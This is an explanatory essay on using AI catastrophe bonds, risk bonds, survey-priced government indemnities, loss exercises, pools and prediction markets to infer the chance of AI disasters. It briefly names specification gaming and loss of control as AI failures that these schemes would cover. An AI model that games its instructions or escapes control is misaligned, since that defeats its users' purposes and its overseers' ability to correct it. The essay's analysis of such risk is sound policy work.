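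Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI bond would fail to sell 90% of the time if the risk were much higher than assumed, and 70% of the time if the assumption were right. A forecaster who had put the chance of the higher risk at 20% would raise it only to 24% after a failed sale. If the 70% were instead 30%, the forecaster would raise it to 43%. A failed sale therefore becomes stronger evidence of higher risk as modelling improves, and is weakest as evidence for the first few bonds.

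A sponsor could make a failed sale more informative by raising the spread in steps until the bonds sold, and publishing the bids. A bond that finds no buyers at 14% but sells out at 16% gives a very different signal from one that nobody will buy at 40%. The bids would also show whether investors refused the bond or the developer decided that cover was too expensive.

### AI risk bonds

AI risk bonds, a related proposal, are aimed at failures of current systems, such as persistent false statements and specification gaming. In specification gaming, a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Investors' principal would be held in escrow and paid to victims if the bond's trigger were met.

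Each developer would write its own trigger and disclose it before the sale. Advocates argue that a fixed list of triggers would soon be out of date because AI systems fail in ways nobody can foresee. Writing a trigger would also force a developer to state what it thinks could go wrong, and forecasters might learn from that statement directly.

However, the bonds' prices would be hard to compare. The table applies the yield model of these bonds to two invented developers. As in the earlier example, the perceived width of outcomes is 25, the safe asset returns 4%, and the investor's risk aversion is 1.

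| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected impact of its AI system | 0 | −25 |
| Impact at which investors lose everything | −100 | −150 |
| Perceived chance of the trigger | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Spread | 3.4% | 1.2% |

Developer B's system is more harmful, but B pays about a third as much because its bond covers only worse disasters. If both developers had chosen −100, B would have paid 9.5%.

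Investors should demand a higher yield when a trigger is vague, as advocates expect, because they can't tell when they will lose money. Advocates also expect a higher yield when a trigger is too narrow, but investors should accept a lower one because they would lose money less often. The advocates' own model implies this. A developer that wanted to look safe could therefore write a trigger that almost nothing would meet.

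Independent auditors are supposed to prevent this by rating both the trigger and the developer's safety practices. They would certify that a developer manages its risks well but would not predict failures. Advocates propose assigning auditors in rotation from an approved pool and banning them from consulting for the companies they audit. This would reduce conflicts of interest. But investors who relied on the ratings would add little information of their own, much like the buyers of AAA-rated credit securities before 2008.

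A simple remedy would be for every developer to sell a small extra bond with a standard trigger. Forecasters could compare these bonds with each other, and developers could keep adapting the triggers on their other bonds to new kinds of failure.

### A government indemnity priced by survey

Trout proposes a compulsory scheme in which the government covers disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a threshold of "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their probability in a yearly survey.

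Surveys usually don't reward respondents for honesty. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) explains that if the outcome will eventually be known, the organiser can pay respondents using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe. This doesn't work for disasters that may never happen or that nobody would survive. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004 that doesn't require a known outcome.

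Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how everybody else will answer it. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) describes how the method scores the answer:

information score = ln(actual share who gave the answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric average of all the predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Respondents earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

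For example, 100 experts say whether the yearly chance of a certain AI disaster is at least 1% or below 1%. Suppose they all know that either 60% of experts have seen evidence for the higher answer or only 20% have, and that the two cases were equally likely to begin with. An expert who has seen such evidence now thinks the first case has a 75% probability, and so predicts that half of the experts will choose the higher answer. An expert who hasn't seen any predicts a third. If everyone else is honest, the scores are:

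| Answer | If 60% have seen the evidence | If 20% have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Below 1% | −0.34 | +0.24 |

An expert who has seen the evidence expects to score 0.11 by giving the higher answer and −0.19 by giving the lower one. An expert who hasn't seen it expects to do better with the lower answer. Experts expect to score better by answering honestly because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do, and so expect others to underestimate how common their own answer is.

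At $10,000 a point, the expert who has seen the evidence gains about $3,000 by answering honestly, which might not be enough to persuade a developer to do so. Suppose a developer is one of 100 respondents and its fee equals the average estimated probability times a $1 trillion loss. If it believes the probability is 1% but answers zero, it cuts its fee by $100 million. With the example's numbers, the survey would have to pay about $330 million a point to outweigh that.

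Trout's alternative is to ignore each developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. But the answer would still raise or lower competitors' fees, so the developer would have a reason to exaggerate the risk. The better safeguard, which Trout also suggests, is to make sure that most respondents are independent experts.

The method has other weaknesses. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that it needs at least 16 responses, and that respondents can earn at least as much by coordinating on dishonest answers as by answering honestly. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes two conditions, identified by Prelec, under which the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero. The first is that people already know how common each opinion is. Trout would bar participants from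 surveying experts shortly before the official survey, but other researchers already publish surveys of AI experts. The second is that people give the same answer for different reasons, as when one expert fears engineered viruses and another fears a loss of control over AI.

The method rewards honest opinions whether or not they are correct. If every expert relied on the same flawed study, the flaw would not show up in their scores.

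The information in this scheme would come from the survey, though Trout calls it market-based because respondents compete to give the best-informed estimates. No seller would lose money if the fee were too low, and no rival could offer a lower one. A forecaster who divided the fee by the government's estimate of the loss would therefore only recover the experts' average estimate of its probability. The fee also seems to depend on compute and not on how careful a developer is. American nuclear operators once paid an indemnity fee based only on a plant's maximum power, which, as Trout points out, gave them no reason to run it more safely.

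Another part of the scheme would produce something closer to a market signal. The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would top up developers' contributions to each project, giving more to projects with many contributors. Because developers would be spending some of their own money, their choice of projects might show which dangers worried them most.

### A yearly loss exercise

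In 2016 the US Treasury began collecting annual data from insurers on terrorism losses. Its Federal Insurance Office now writes a detailed scenario of a hypothetical attack each year and asks insurers what it would cost them. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies where the plane crashes and how quickly the cloud service recovers. Insurers then estimate their losses and work out how much they and the government would each pay.

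Taking part has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million of relevant premiums, and at least 90% respond. More than 700 insurers were expected to take part in 2017. By comparison, 57 firms joined a voluntary exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

The exercise estimates how large the loss would be if the scenario happened, but not how likely the scenario is. If insurers estimated that an AI-run attack on cloud services would cost $40 billion, the expected annual loss would be $400 million at a yearly probability of 1% and $4 million at 0.01%. *Dark Speculation*, an earlier paper by Carpenter and others, proposes asking underwriters to estimate the probability as well.

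Detailed scenarios make probabilities harder to judge. In one of the Treasury's scenarios, a radioactive car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023. The probability of that exact event is practically zero, so an underwriter would have to estimate the probability of a whole class of similar attacks. People also tend to find detailed stories more convincing than vague ones. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more probable than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, although the second includes the first.

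*Dark Speculation* argues that underwriters would temper exaggerated fears by giving implausible stories little weight. It concedes that their estimates can't be checked unless the catastrophe happens, but it treats the errors as random and assumes they average out. If most insurers used the same model, they would make the same error, and averaging would not remove it. They would also lose nothing by being wrong, and those that wanted Congress to share AI losses might prefer a high estimate.

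The spread of AI exclusions would also lower insurers' loss estimates, even if an attack would be just as harmful. An insurer that had removed AI from its policies could truthfully report a small loss from a devastating AI attack. The estimates would still be useful, because comparing them with total damage would show how much victims and taxpayers would have to bear.

### Compulsory cover and pools

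Based on conversations with insurers, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that a few might offer a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover for an annual premium of roughly 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. The paper predicts that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

The annual chance of a catastrophe that these figures imply depends on the load. If any claim used up the full limit, the chance would be 3% to 5% with a load of half the premium, but only 0.5% to 0.9% if the insurers charged 11 times the expected loss, as the actuaries did when facing an ambiguous risk. The figures also come from conversations, and no insurer had to honour them.

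Trout's article proposes a law that would require the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover each. Their policies could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The purchase requirement would remove adverse selection, since the riskiest developers could not be the only buyers. A broader law with limits of about $100 million would be far less useful to forecasters, because premiums would mostly reflect everyday claims and insurers could exclude catastrophes.

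Since ordinary insurers would not supply $2 billion, the article proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual and threatening to make insurers form a pool if the developers did not. The developers could lend the mutual their engineers, so its premiums might reflect knowledge that outside insurers lack.

But a new mutual needs capital before it needs accurate prices. If five developers wanted to build a $2 billion fund over five years, each would pay $80 million a year whether the yearly chance of a disaster was 0.1% or 5%. There would also be only one insurer, so nobody could compare independent quotes. Differences between members' premiums would probably reveal more about risk than the total, as they do for nuclear reactors, unless members agreed to pay equal shares.

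Other proposals add a role for government. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) combines compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the largest. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act and introduce it in stages. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* would make insurance compulsory only for certain uses of AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes a pool as the next plausible step for industries whose members use AI in similar ways, and a public backstop as having little political support until an AI disaster has hit many insurers at once.

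Prices for several private layers of cover would give forecasters more information than the price of one policy. Suppose reinsurers charged 5% of the limit for the layer from $500 million to $1 billion, and 4% for the layer from $1 billion to $2 billion. If the load took the same share of both prices, the expected payout per dollar of cover would be only a fifth lower in the higher layer. This would suggest that most of the accidents reinsurers feared would cost well over $1 billion. A minimum charge, like the one the nuclear pools used, could produce the same pattern.

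Trout and colleagues suggest that a government could share summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. If insurers received the scores in confidence and priced accordingly, their premiums could give forecasters and other outsiders information not available from any public source, which few of the other proposals would do.

The same blueprint also contains more modest proposals that could help sooner. It describes eight parts of a working AI insurance market: incident data, catastrophe modelling, safety standards, clear contracts, testing of customers, pricing, monitoring, and handling of incidents and claims. Insurers would share a database of incidents, and large companies would have to disclose severe ones. Regulators would also collect totals that don't yet exist for AI cover, such as the number of policies, the premiums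 and the share paid out in claims. If insurers collected $200 million in premiums for $10 billion of cover and paid out $90 million, a forecaster would know that cover cost 2% of the limit and that claims came to 0.9%.

### Prediction markets and expert forecasts

A forecaster could also skip insurance and use a prediction market or ask experts directly. The table compares these options with the proposals above.

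| Method | Cost | What participants lose if they are wrong | Extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe bonds | About $40 million a year above expected losses | Principal | Only up to the principal |
| AI risk bonds | Load and audit fees | Principal | Only harm the issuer chose to cover |
| Indemnity survey | Rewards for respondents | Nothing, unless their answers are dishonest | Covered, but nobody can check the answers |
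| Yearly loss exercise | A few million dollars a year, plus insurers' time | Nothing | Size of the loss only |
| Compulsory pool | Premiums and capital | Members' capital | Up to the required limit |
| Prediction market | Low, unless somebody subsidises it | The stake | Poorly covered |
| Expert forecasts | Low | Reputation or part of a prize | Covered, but nobody can check the answers |

The five developers in the AI Frontiers proposal would pay $50 million a year for insurance with expected losses of $7 million to $10 million, or about $40 million more than the expected losses. They would get cover for their money, but a forecaster who wanted only a probability could buy many years of surveys with that $40 million.

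Prediction markets give traders a strong incentive to correct prices for events that will be decided soon, but a weak one for rare, distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI disaster happens within five years, and it trades at 5 cents. A trader who thinks the probability is only 1% can bet against the disaster for 95 cents and expect to get back 99 cents, a profit of about 4% over five years. A savings account might pay that in a single year, so the price can stay five times too high even if the trader is right. Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes. Catastrophe bonds already avoid it because their collateral earns interest.

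*Dark Speculation* also objects that most prediction markets use vague questions, such as whether a terrorist attack will occur in Paris by some date. Its own scenarios are much more specific, and its underwriters have experience estimating the probability and cost of such events. According to Trout's article, prediction markets might one day help governments set premiums for public cover, but they need considerable work first.

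Expert forecasts have their own incentive problem, which depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an expert believes a disaster has a 1% chance and considers reporting 0.1% instead. Under the Brier score, with a prize of $10,000 a point, the false report would cost the expert only 81 cents on average. Under a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something that happens, it would cost about $141.

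Both rules need an outcome, so they work best for smaller accidents that happen every year. The shared incident database would supply those outcomes. An organiser could ask experts how many AI incidents will cost more than $10 million next year, score their answers, and give more weight to the best forecasters when asking about catastrophes. Skill at predicting ordinary accidents can be measured, though it may not carry over to catastrophes.
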